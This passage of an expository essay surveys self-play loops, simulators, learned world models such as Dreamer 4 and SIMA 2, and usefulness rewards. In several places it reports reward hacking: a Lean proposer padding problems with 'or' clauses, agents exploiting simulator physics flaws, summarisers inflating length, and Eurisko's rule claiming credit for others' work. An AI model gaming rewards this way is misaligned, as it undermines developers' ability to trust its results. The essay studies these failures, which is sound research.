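In another experiment, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let in 5% of the bad programs. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict filter. But letting in 5% from the start had done almost no harm, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the gap.

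In what Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox, with the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the interpreter. Their explanation is that this proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts come to agree most quickly. That doesn't fit well with their statement elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest on ambiguous puzzles. In the invented language, the run with the ungrounded proposer ended lower than the run with the grounded one. The difference in speed does appear in the Python runs, but I would not rely much on the explanation.

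Even the filtered loop stopped improving. When the interpreter supplied both rewards, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until step 440 as it went back over stored puzzles, and hardly at all after that. Late in a strictly filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's puzzles qualified for training. The loop mainly lacked puzzles at the right difficulty for the solver, so loosening the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the loop.

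### Hard problems that teach nothing

A puzzle can have a definite answer and suitable difficulty and still be useless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in formal mathematics, where Lean checks correctness. They took 3,323 Lean problems, from school to undergraduate level, and tried to solve as many as possible with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained heavily on Lean. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote an easier, related one for the solver to practise on. The proposer's reward resembled the one in Absolute Zero, except that the easiest 30% of the new problems also earned no reward.

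Over a long run, the proposer learned to write conclusions that joined many statements with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the originals, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Proving any one of A, B or C is enough to prove "A or B or C", so such a problem can look hard yet be solved often enough to earn a good reward. The solver had more solvable problems to train on, but training on them didn't help it with the problems it was meant to solve.

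The researchers added a third role, the guide, played by a frozen copy of the model. The guide reads each new problem alongside its target and scores it for relevance and clarity from 0 to 1. This score multiplies the proposer's other reward. If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, that other reward is 0.75, and a guide score of 0.2 reduces it to 0.15. With the guide, the new problems stayed about as short and simple as the originals.

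The guide had a smaller effect on the solver. Bailey and colleagues estimate from curves fitted to the runs that the loop would eventually solve 67.1% of the problems with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this one is only slightly larger, although the guided run was also ahead throughout training. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems levelled off about 7 points below the guided loop.

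After 6.3 million attempts, the guided model had also solved more of the problems than a version with 671 billion parameters solved in four attempts at each. The result is less impressive because the small model had been training on those same problems.

Before the main run, the researchers wrote their own judgement of what makes a good problem into the guide's instructions. They read the problems generated during a long test run, noted what was wrong with them, and rewrote the instructions until the guide penalised those faults.

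A solver can also cause its proposer to stop learning. Under one common training method, the solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it solved a problem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from, and the loop did no better than ordinary training by the same method.

Chen and Li (2026) analyse loops like this one in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They model theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. They prove that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if the network is well connected and the proposer moves through it by a certain kind of random walk. Real proposers drift towards artificially complex theorems, so Chen and Li also propose a measure of diversity to counteract this. However, their proof doesn't show how many of the theorems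 anyone would want.

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a loop keeps improving only if the epiplexity of its data, the amount of structure a limited observer can learn from them, increases from round to round. The model has nothing to learn from tasks that are too easy, and it can't tell tasks that are too hard from noise.

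They say that to meet this condition, a loop needs tasks that are easier to write and check than to solve, and improvements in the solver must also improve the proposer and the judge. The model's size or thinking time should grow as the tasks become richer. The loop should also keep collecting outside information, because a fixed source will run out of new things for the model to learn.

Liu and colleagues' preliminary evidence fits this diagnosis but doesn't prove it. In small experiments with puzzles like those in Absolute Zero, learnable structure fluctuated sharply during self-play instead of rising. Puzzles that asked for a whole program contained much more learnable structure than the other kinds. Liu and colleagues accept, as Finzi and colleagues did, that such structure isn't always useful for the task at hand.

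### Letting in a little of the world

One remedy is to show the proposer problems that people want solved. Bailey and colleagues tested how much this can matter by hiding the unsolved problems from the proposer and removing the guide. The loop then did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the proposer still produced many difficult problems. When the proposer could see the unsolved problems, the estimated ceiling was 65.5%, still without a guide. Seeing these problems therefore helped the loop more than the guide's assessment of new ones.

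*SPICE* (2025) uses documents instead. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes questions based on a large collection of texts, and another copy, the reasoner, answers them without seeing the texts. The documents give the challenger information that the reasoner lacks, and they tie the answers to text that neither copy generated. *SPICE* reports strong improvements on tests of mathematics and general reasoning compared with self-play without documents.

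This loop stays closed if developers store the whole collection before training starts, but not if the challenger can read new web pages as they appear. Some of those pages may be about what people want, but the challenger is still rewarded for writing questions of the right difficulty.

Human examples can also serve as an anchor. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a small number of them to steer a self-play loop. Each example costs more than a document, but unlike an encyclopedia article, it can show directly what a person regards as a good question.

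Another problem is that an agent will often fail somewhere in a long task with dozens of steps, and if only the final result is rewarded, it learns nothing from the attempt. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) addresses this by having the loop generate tasks that break down into subtasks, each with its own check. Near the end of training, about 22% of the solver's attempts received no reward, compared with 39% without the subtasks.

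The method beat the stronger of two earlier self-play methods by 18.67 points in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and by 7.23 points in ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. Training on human-written tasks still worked better. The gap was smallest in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where a model with 30 billion parameters completed 59.67% of the test tasks after self-play and 62.65% after training on human-written tasks. *Explorer-Zero* also found self-play useful as a first stage before training on human-written tasks. In all three environments, people had already decided what the agent could do and what the objects were for, so self-generated tasks had a good chance of resembling real ones.

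### Starting from nothing

All of these loops begin with a pretrained model or at least a subject that people chose. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed almost all of this human input. They started two small networks from random parameters and trained neither on natural data. One network, the generator, writes programs in a minimal language, and the computer runs them to produce sequences of bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that can encode text, sound or anything else. The other network, the learner, tries to predict each byte from the ones before it.

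The language has eight basic instructions and ten abbreviations for common combinations of them. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error, and with enough time and memory the language could express any computation. Nearly all of these programs are useless for training, so the generator needs a reward that leads it to the useful ones. The most obvious reward, based on how hard the sequence is to predict, would have rewarded it for random bytes, the same problem as with the television in the maze.

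The reward they settled on compares a new sequence with what the learner has recently managed to learn:

$$r=\Big|\big\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; P\odot(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\big\rangle\Big|$$

Here $L$ is the learner's prediction error on the sequence $y$, and the gradient $\nabla L$ lists how that error would respond to a small change in each parameter. $\theta_{\text{now}}$ are the learner's current parameters, and $\theta_{\text{past}}$ are its parameters from halfway back through training (in round 1,000, those from round 500). $P$ rescales each parameter according to the size of the training algorithm's steps. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results.

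Suppose, without $P$, that the learner has only two parameters, and that since the halfway point the first has moved by 3 and the second hasn't moved. A sequence with a gradient of 0.5 on the first parameter and 0 on the second earns 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the two gradients are swapped, it earns nothing. A sequence the learner has already mastered has almost no gradient, and random bytes push the parameters in directions unrelated to the learner's past progress, so both earn little.

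The researchers then tested the learner on natural data. The table shows the average number of bits it needed to predict each byte. Lower is better, and blind guessing needs 8 bits. Each figure comes from averaging the predictions of four learners with about a million parameters each.

| Test data | After self-play | After training on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Source code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
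| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |

On web text, 5.34 bits per byte is equivalent to choosing among about 40 equally likely bytes, compared with 256 for blind guessing. That is a large effect for a network that has never trained on a sentence, but the network is still a very poor language model, since large models trained on text need less than one bit per byte. The DNA figure is less impressive than it looks, because the data use only eight symbols and guessing evenly among them would need only 3 bits.

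Prediction improved steadily with computing power. The researchers fitted the error on each kind of data with a curve of the form

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $E$ is a floor that more computation cannot lower. For web text $\alpha$ was 0.123, which means that ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. This is at least as fast as published rates for training on real text, but Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor itself to be higher without natural data. All their models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so nobody knows yet whether the trend continues at the size of a useful language model.

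This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because at test time the learner can see the earlier part of each text, which supplies information about what comes next. Self-play taught it to use that information by copying, noticing repetition and working out rules from examples. After enough examples, it could reverse strings almost perfectly, and it could work out from examples alone that it was supposed to add two numbers.

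The generator also improved. Within 512 rounds, it wrote programs that produce Fibonacci-like and geometric sequences, while a search through 164 million random programs found neither. New learners also extracted more structure from the output of later generators, so this small loop seems to meet the condition that Liu and colleagues set.

The loop was not fully closed. The researchers chose some of the training settings by looking at the error on web text and DNA, and they picked the reward after trying several at small scale. Such choices can carry far too little information into the loop to explain the results, but they did help make it work. Self-play was better practice than a hand-designed grammar for images, music and speech, but worse for text and code.

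Cowsik and colleagues distinguish patterns that appear in many kinds of data from facts about a particular world, and they expect computation to supply only the patterns. What people want is one of those facts. They therefore see self-play as a possible first stage before ordinary training. In one test, a network with 24.4 million parameters that had gone through self-play needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These savings don't account for the resources used in self-play, and the difference in error between the two networks was much smaller by the end of training.

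## Training in simulators and learned world models

A network trained only on random programs cannot learn how a cup falls or a wing stalls. Developers can bring such facts into a closed loop by building them into a simulator, as CartPole's programmer did with gravity. People measure the facts beforehand, and the agent can then practise for as long as the computer runs.

Unlike the rules of chess, a simulator describes something outside the computer, so it can be wrong. An agent trained only in the simulator cannot detect where it is wrong.

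Engineers write the equations for a hand-built simulator, so its world is only as rich as the physics and other characters they manage to program, as the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) note in *SIMA 2*. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what follows from an action. It needs no hand-written equations, but it can be trusted only in situations that resemble its recordings, and its mistakes are harder to foresee.

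### What a small error can cost

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's real return can differ from its simulated return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted sum of rewards when policy $\pi$ starts in state $s$ of the real environment, and $\hat V^\pi(s)$ the same quantity in the simulator. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the simulator's rewards. To get $\epsilon_T$, add up the errors in the probabilities of all possible next states, and take the largest such sum for any current state and policy. Then

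$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter, or about 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. If a model gets rewards slightly wrong, the error in its predicted return can grow in proportion to this horizon. If it gets the next state slightly wrong, the error can grow with the square of the horizon, because an early mistake affects the predictions for every later step.

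Suppose the rewards are exact, but at every step the simulator moves 1% of the probability from the right outcome to a wrong one. One probability is then too low by 0.01 and another too high by 0.01, so $\epsilon_T=0.02$. With $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn more than 100, so the lemma's error bound of 99 guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the simulation go astray by another 1% at every step without limit, until more than all of the probability is in the wrong place. By keeping track of how much is still right, they obtain

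$$\left|V^\pi(s)-\hat V^\pi(s)\right|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma\,(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

which gives 49.7 in the example. No better general bound exists, because they also construct a case that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent sits forever in a state that pays 1 per step. In the simulator, it has a small chance at each step of slipping into a state that pays nothing and that it can never leave.

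A shorter horizon greatly reduces the possible error. With $\gamma=0.9$, or about ten steps, the same simulator's estimate of a policy's return can be off by at most 0.83 out of a possible 10.

The bounds above apply to a policy chosen in advance. If the agent instead searches for the policy that does best in the simulator, the possible loss doubles, because the simulator may underrate the truly best policy and overrate the one the agent picks. In the 100-step example, the agent could lose 99.5 of 100 points, so even the sharper bound guarantees almost nothing.

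Real simulators usually do much better than this worst case, and an exact version of the lemma shows why. Jamieson, in *lecture 2b*, of a University of Washington course, writes the gap as

$$Q^\pi-\hat Q^\pi=\gamma\,(I-\gamma\hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P-\hat P)\,V^\pi$$

$Q^\pi$ is the value of taking a particular first action and then following $\pi$, while $P$ and $\hat P$ are the real and simulated probabilities of each next state. The inverse adds up how often the policy visits each situation in the simulator, giving less weight to later visits. An error therefore matters only if the policy reaches the situation where it occurs and the outcomes that the simulator confuses differ in real value. For example, a driving simulator can get the clouds wrong without harm, because outcomes that differ only in their clouds have the same value.

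### Why training finds the mistakes

The same identity explains why it is hard to stop agents from exploiting a simulator's errors. Rearranged, it shows that a policy's simulated return equals its real return plus the amount by which the simulator overestimates it. Because the agent is trained only on this total, the learning algorithm reinforces getting better at the task and moving to states where the simulator overestimates the return in the same way.

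A simulator might score 999 out of 1,000 strategies accurately, giving each at most 10. The remaining strategy scores 50 by making the simulated robot pass through the floor, but would earn nothing on a real robot. Someone who tested strategies at random would find the simulator excellent, since its average error is only 0.05. An optimiser will choose the strategy that passes through the floor. This is reward hacking that exploits a flaw in the simulator's physics rather than in the reward.

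One way to keep policies from exploiting a world model's errors is to train several models on the same data, since their predictions tend to differ where data is sparse, and to limit simulated rollouts to a few steps. *When to Trust Your Model* reports that this combination was enough to prevent such exploitation. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that short rollouts can reduce the error, which typically grows with the square of the horizon. But the rollouts have to start from real states, so the method still needs recorded data.

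According to *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (2020), in some environments an agent with an imperfect model needs about as much real experience as one without it. Under conditions that rule out these environments, the amount needed depends on how many state-action pairs the model gets wrong, not on the size of the environment. A simulator that is right nearly everywhere could therefore reduce the need for real experience, provided engineers can test it where it is wrong.

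### Physics that engineers wrote down

Engineers often know that a number in their simulator is wrong without knowing the right value. Domain randomisation deals with this by training in many slightly different simulators at once. If $\xi$ stands for the uncertain settings, such as friction, mass and sensor delay, and $J_\xi(\pi)$ is the return with those settings, the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J_\xi(\pi)\big]$$

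where the engineers choose the range of settings $p(\xi)$.

Suppose a robot has to slide a box that weighs 100 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a push of just over 30 newtons moves it, and an agent trained on that value alone may learn to push with 31. If the real coefficient is 0.4, that push won't move the box. An agent that has practised with every value from 0.2 to 0.5 will learn to push harder whenever the box doesn't move. Randomisation also makes the simulator harder to exploit, since a trick that depends on one exact setting gets little reward on average. But if every version of the simulator leaves out wind, the agent will still be unprepared for it, and a range that is too wide can produce a policy that is too cautious everywhere. In 2018 OpenAI used randomisation to train a robot hand in simulation, and the real hand could then turn a block in its fingers.

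Two later results persuaded many engineers that controllers trained in simulators could handle demanding machines. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a controller for a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, for fusion research. The controller must adjust the voltages of the magnetic coils thousands of times a second. It learned entirely in a simulator, then ran on the real machine without further training and held the plasma in several shapes the physicists had asked for.

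The simulator's equations alone were not enough for this, so the researchers used data from earlier experiments to set plausible ranges for plasma properties they could not predict, and varied those properties during training. They also knew that the simulator was unreliable in certain states and had no way to correct its errors there, so they penalised the agent for going near those states.

Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift, which beat three human champions in most of its races. Swift first practised in a simulator. The researchers then flew it on the real track, compared its flight with the simulator's predictions, and corrected how the simulator modelled the drone's vision and the forces on it. Swift trained again in the corrected simulator before it raced, so its training was a closed loop except for a small amount of real flying.

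In both cases the physics was mostly known, the goal was easy to measure, and the controller kept using real sensor readings after training. A controller that checks the plasma's position thousands of times a second can correct a small error before it grows. The simulation lemma's worst case doesn't account for this kind of correction. Swift's success was also limited to one course, known in advance. These results provide little evidence about tasks for which we have no equations describing the physics.

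### Dreamer 4

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play the video game Minecraft without interacting with the game. Its only data were 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, with their keystrokes and mouse movements. The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced person about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. The player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone, smelt iron and dig deep, in a world that is different every time.

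In the first of three training stages, one network learned to compress video frames, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The two networks have 2 billion parameters in total. The model then learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards, which came from events logged in the recordings, such as a player obtaining an item. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the model. Each imagined stretch of play began from a moment in the recordings, and a separate part of the network estimated the rewards that would follow the end of that stretch.

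Several parts of the design address errors that pile up. The model produces each frame by starting from noise and cleaning it up, as image generators do. It takes four steps instead of the usual 64 or more, which makes it fast enough to run in real time on one graphics chip. It learns to predict the clean frame directly, because the standard alternative left faint errors that accumulated over long videos. The model also receives past frames with a little noise added, so that small flaws in its own output don't disrupt later frames.

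Other choices keep the model from overstating the agent's success. The researchers trained the agent to imitate clips in which players succeeded, but trained the frame predictor on a representative sample, since a predictor trained only on successes would predict success too often. The predictor receives the agent's actions but not its current goal, so it can't learn to predict that iron will appear because the agent's goal is to get it. A penalty also discourages the agent from straying far from how people played, which keeps it in the part of the game that the model's training data covers.

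Hafner and colleagues then ran Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent based on Google's Gemma 3 model, which had only imitated the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about seven episodes (0.7%). Earlier agents had found diamonds only after practising in the game. Practice in imagination also made the agent faster than imitation alone did, and helped most with the hardest items.

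The seven diamonds show that the method can work, but an agent that fails 99% of the time is too unreliable to depend on. The researchers also helped it by providing a fixed list of subtasks leading to a diamond. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and it sometimes shows the wrong items in a player's inventory. Still, a person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. Only 5 could be completed in the best earlier model, which tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

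Murphy compares the recipe to that of language models, which also learn from a vast human record before they practise on their own output. The comparison suggests that recordings could supply much of what engineers now write by hand. In one test, the model saw all the videos but had the actions for only 100 hours of them. By one measure of image accuracy, this gave 85% of the benefit of having all the actions. If the result carries over to film of the real world, where nobody logs the actions, models could learn from an enormous amount of it. Hafner and colleagues have also trained the model on video of a robot arm. People could steer the imagined arm to pick up objects, but the team did not use the model to control a real arm.

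### Practice set and marked by Gemini

Dreamer 4's rewards came from events logged in the recordings. Most games and nearly all of real life have no such log. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent for three-dimensional games, instead gets its tasks and scores from copies of the company's Gemini model.

The agent is itself a small Gemini model. It works from the screen image and sends keystrokes and mouse movements, as a person would. It learned mostly from recorded human play, then by reinforcement learning on tasks suggested mainly by people. This training mattered a great deal, since ordinary Gemini models succeeded at only 3.2% to 7.0% of the test tasks in the training games.

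After that the loop can run without people. One Gemini model uses the current scene to set a task that the agent can probably do. The agent tries it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. The agent trains on the scored attempts. The first model can also set more tasks that practise the skills with low scores. Human judgement enters through the scoring instructions, which the researchers adjusted until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of videos.

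The SIMA Team tested this in ASKA, a game about running a Viking village that SIMA 2 had never seen. The agent at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played for hours.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the same Gemini model supplied both the scores and the training reward, so an agent could learn to produce whatever that model scores highly. The scoring instructions also give credit for avoiding unnecessary actions, which may favour an agent that has practised the same tasks. Better evidence comes from a test in which people told the agent what to do next and watched how far it got. After practising on tasks set by Gemini, it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

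The researchers also let SIMA 2 practise inside Genie 3, a learned world model that generates explorable scenes from a description. The agent trained on city scenes, and its scores there often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, which it had not trained on. The whole loop ran on neural networks, which generated the world, set the tasks, controlled the agent and scored its attempts. But the tasks mainly involved finding things, such as a red mushroom. Genie 3 offers only camera movement and a single all-purpose button for interacting with objects, as Hafner and colleagues point out, so it could not yet teach an agent to use a tool.

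SIMA 2 still has difficulty with long tasks and retains little memory of what it has done. Its training also reduced the base model's scores by about 15% on competition mathematics and nearly 20% on a test of science questions. The SIMA Team call these losses modest, which seems to understate them.

### Simulated websites, tools and customers

Many agents work with text, browsing websites, calling software tools and talking to customers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators for such work, which it calls text world models. Given a web page and a click, for instance, such a model writes the page that would come next.

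Some of these simulators are programs written by a language model, and they behave the same way every time. In others, a language model generates the response, which covers more situations but less consistently. A language model trained on recorded interactions can correctly predict the next state about 99% of the time in tightly structured text games. At that rate, it has only about a 61% chance of getting 50 steps in a row right, if the errors are independent. Accuracy is markedly lower on open-ended tasks such as shopping.

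Accuracy can also be the wrong measure of a simulator. A predicted shopping page may match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent is looking for. One surveyed method therefore scores the simulator by whether the agent would make the same choice on both pages.

Simulated practice can still be useful. In one experiment, an agent learned as much from 1,000 simulated interactions as from 1,000 real ones. In another, agents trained in a simulator did better on a benchmark of office tasks than agents trained in the real software. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because the simulator gave steadier feedback. The usual danger is that an agent reaches situations the simulator wasn't trained on, and the simulator then generates fabricated responses. One project limits this by storing the state of each simulated world in a database, so that, for example, a booking stays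 cancelled after the agent cancels it.

The survey also covers simulations of people, the part of the world that matters most to whether anyone will value the results. Developers often use a language model to simulate the customer, and the simulated customer tends to be very easy to deal with. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks and found many of the simulators too polite and too forgiving. Naous and colleagues trained a model on 384,000 real conversations to behave more like a user. Agents succeeded much less often with this model than with a GPT-4o model prompted to act like a user.

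An agent trained on simulated customers who are easy to please may learn that a vague answer is good enough, since they never get annoyed. In the terms of the simulation lemma, the simulator gets both the reward and the next state wrong, and these errors can accumulate over a long conversation. Another study found that simulated users were less faithful for some demographic groups and dialects than for others, so the people whom the simulator represents worst may also get the worst service. Li and colleagues warn that researchers often judge simulated users with other language models, in which case an improvement may only mean closer agreement with the judge. One exception is the training system UserRL, whose gains were confirmed in tests with real people.

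### What is hardest to simulate

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, made a more general objection in TechTalks' *Reinforcement learning for the real world*. He argued that we most need machines to learn the things people do far better than they do, and that these are also the hardest to simulate. A good driving simulator, for example, must include other drivers who behave realistically, and he argued that anyone who could program those would already have a self-driving car. He asked whether it is "easier to create a brain" or "easier to create the universe", and thought the brain was easier.

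Levine wanted agents to learn from large stores of real data because he had seen how slow it was for robots to gather new data through practice. In 2016 he and his colleagues at Google had 14 robots practise picking things up and collected more than half a million attempts, which was too much work to repeat for every skill.

His argument is strong against hand-written simulators but weaker against learned ones, because Dreamer 4 does much of what he asked for. It learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and builds a simulator in the process. With good recordings of traffic, developers don't need to program the other drivers. But recordings only show what people did, and an agent meant to outdo them must also learn what happens when it does something they never tried.

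The successes also show that simulation can do a good deal of useful work. The tokamak and the drone were hard to control, but their physics was well understood. The job scheduling that AlphaEvolve improved with records of past workloads was also difficult but well understood. People had struggled with these tasks because they required fast reactions or an enormous search, and practice in a simulator helps with both. It helps much less when nobody knows how something would behave, as with a new drug or an untested alloy.

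For problems of that kind, some companies have begun to use experimental results as the reward. Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers launched in 2025, said in its opening statement that it is building automated laboratories in which AI systems propose physics and chemistry experiments and learn from the results. One of its first goals is to find better superconductors. The company also pointed out that laboratories produce failed experiments, which scientists seldom publish, so models can't learn about them from text. The statement describes a plan and is not yet evidence that the method works.

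A laboratory connects the loop to the real world, but experiments are slow. If an experiment takes an hour and a laboratory can run 100 at a time, it gets 2,400 results a day, while AlphaZero could play millions of games. A company with such a laboratory will probably still do most of its searching in simulation and save experiments for the most promising candidates and for cases where the simulator is least reliable. Persuasion can't change the result of an experiment, although a badly calibrated instrument can still make it misleading. Experiments also measure only what the researchers decided to measure. An agent rewarded for finding superconductivity at a high temperature might find a material that is too brittle or too poisonous to use, unless the researchers also test for those properties.

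## Scoring an agent by its usefulness to other agents

Most of the rewards described so far rate an agent's own answer. A reward can also rate how much the answer helps someone else, as when a school judges a tutor by the pupil's next exam. If the pupil is another program, a computer can repeat this test thousands of times without a person. Being useful to others is closer to what people mean by value than being confident or writing hard puzzles, but an answer may help a program and still be something no person would want.

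### Measuring help

A usefulness reward equals the improvement that one agent's output brings to another agent's performance. Call the agents the helper and the receiver. If the receiver earns a score $S$ on some task, the helper's output $o$ is worth

$$U(o)=\mathbb{E}[S\mid o]-\mathbb{E}[S\mid \text{no output}]$$

The second term stops the helper from earning credit for advising a receiver that would have succeeded anyway.

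Suppose a solver gets 40% of a certain kind of problem right on its own, 55% with a hint, and 70% when the helper gives it the answer. The last figure is below 100% because the solver sometimes rejects the answer or copies it wrongly. If the reward is the increase in the solver's accuracy, the helper gets 0.15 for the hint and 0.30 for the answer. Training on this reward would teach the helper to give answers, although the solver learns nothing from them.

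A different test can remove this flaw. The solver studies the helper's output, loses access to it, and then works on new problems of the same kind. An answer to the old problem now scores 0. If the hint taught a method that raises the solver's success rate to 50% on the new problems, it scores 0.10. The helper must not be able to predict the new problems, or it could include their answers in its output.

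The new test is also noisier because the gains are smaller. If the solver attempts 64 problems with the hint's lesson and another 64 without it, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is almost as large as the gain.

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the flaw in a small language model. A speaker summarised a passage, and a frozen listener answered a question from the summary alone. The speaker received a higher reward when the listener answered correctly. With no limit on length, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, because including more of the passage was an easy way to help the listener.

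With a strong penalty for length, the speaker instead began to drop small grammatical words, as people used to do in telegrams. Adding a penalty for text to which the listener assigned low probability mostly prevented this. The researchers had hoped that the need to be understood would improve the speaker's grammar, as it may do for children, but no version of the reward improved it. In an earlier test, deleting the most common words from the original passages reduced the listener's accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the reward gave the speaker little incentive to keep them, even though human readers would have missed them more.

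### Older economies of agents

Researchers worked on this kind of reward long before language models existed. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, studied what they called difference rewards for large groups of agents. Agent $i$ earns

$$D_i=G(z)-G(z_{-i})$$

where $G$ scores the whole group, $z$ is what happened, and $z_{-i}$ is what would have happened without agent $i$'s contribution. If a team of cleaning robots finishes 12 rooms, and would have finished 11 without one of its members, that member earns 1, even if it cleaned four rooms itself. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises its own reward raises the group's score by the same amount. The usefulness reward is the special case in which $G$ is the receiver's score.

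Calculating $G(z_{-i})$ for every agent can take a lot of computation. John Holland's bucket brigade, which he developed in the 1980s for systems made of many simple if-then rules, instead has rules pass credit to each other. Each rule has a strength, and rules that fit the current situation bid a share of it for the right to act. The winner gives its bid to the rules that set up the situation, which lowers its own strength and raises theirs. When the environment gives a reward, it adds to the strength of the rules active at that moment.

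If the last rule in a sequence always bids 10% of its strength and receives 1 from the environment, its strength settles at 10, where its bid equals what it receives. The rule before it receives that bid of 1, so its strength settles at 10 as well. Over many trials the reward spreads back to the start of the sequence, much as the result of a backgammon game spread back through TD-Gammon's estimates.

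Systems that score agents this way tend to attract parasites, which gain credit for work they didn't do. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko rated its own rules by the discoveries they had contributed to, and one rule gained a high rating by adding its name to the credits of other rules' discoveries. Eric Baum, in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), tried to prevent this with property rights and a ban on creating money. His agents took turns owning a simulated table of blocks. To act, an agent had to buy the table from its current owner, and it profited only if it left the blocks in a state for which the next buyer would pay more. Money entered only when the agents made progress on the puzzle Baum set. He reported that they learned to solve harder block-stacking puzzles than earlier learning programs had, although he gave them some intermediate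 rewards and useful features to start with.

### Teachers that already know the answer

With language models, researchers can test usefulness directly by showing one model's output to another. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did this at Sakana AI. Their teacher receives a problem together with its solution and has only to explain how to get from one to the other. This avoids the usual difficulty that a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. A student model then reads the explanation, and the teacher's reward is

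$$r=r_{\text{SS}}-\lambda\,r_{\text{KL}}$$

The term $r_{\text{SS}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the known solution after reading the explanation. It averages over the words of the solution and gives extra weight to the word the student finds least likely. On its own, this term would reward a teacher for just repeating the solution.

The term $r_{\text{KL}}$ guards against that. The teacher sees the solution as it writes each word, and the term measures how far its predictions differ from those of a student that has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. If only two words are possible and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90%, the term is about 0.37 when the student gives it 50% and about 3.8 when the student gives it 1%. The term therefore penalizes a step that the student could almost have taken itself much less than a solution that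 the explanation hasn't led up to.

The formula doesn't subtract what the student would have done without help. This does no harm, because training compares 64 explanations of the same problem with one another, and the amount subtracted would be the same for all of them.

The teacher had 7 billion parameters and trained on fewer than 17,000 math and coding problems. New students then learned from its explanations and were evaluated on three outside tests: a math competition, a broader set of math problems, and graduate-level science questions.

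| Student | Before | After explanations adapted from DeepSeek-R1 | After the small teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and another company had cleaned up its explanations before they were used. The small teacher's lead over it is modest, and part of that lead comes from the competition, which has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score on that test by 3.3 points. It is still impressive that such a small teacher performed comparably.

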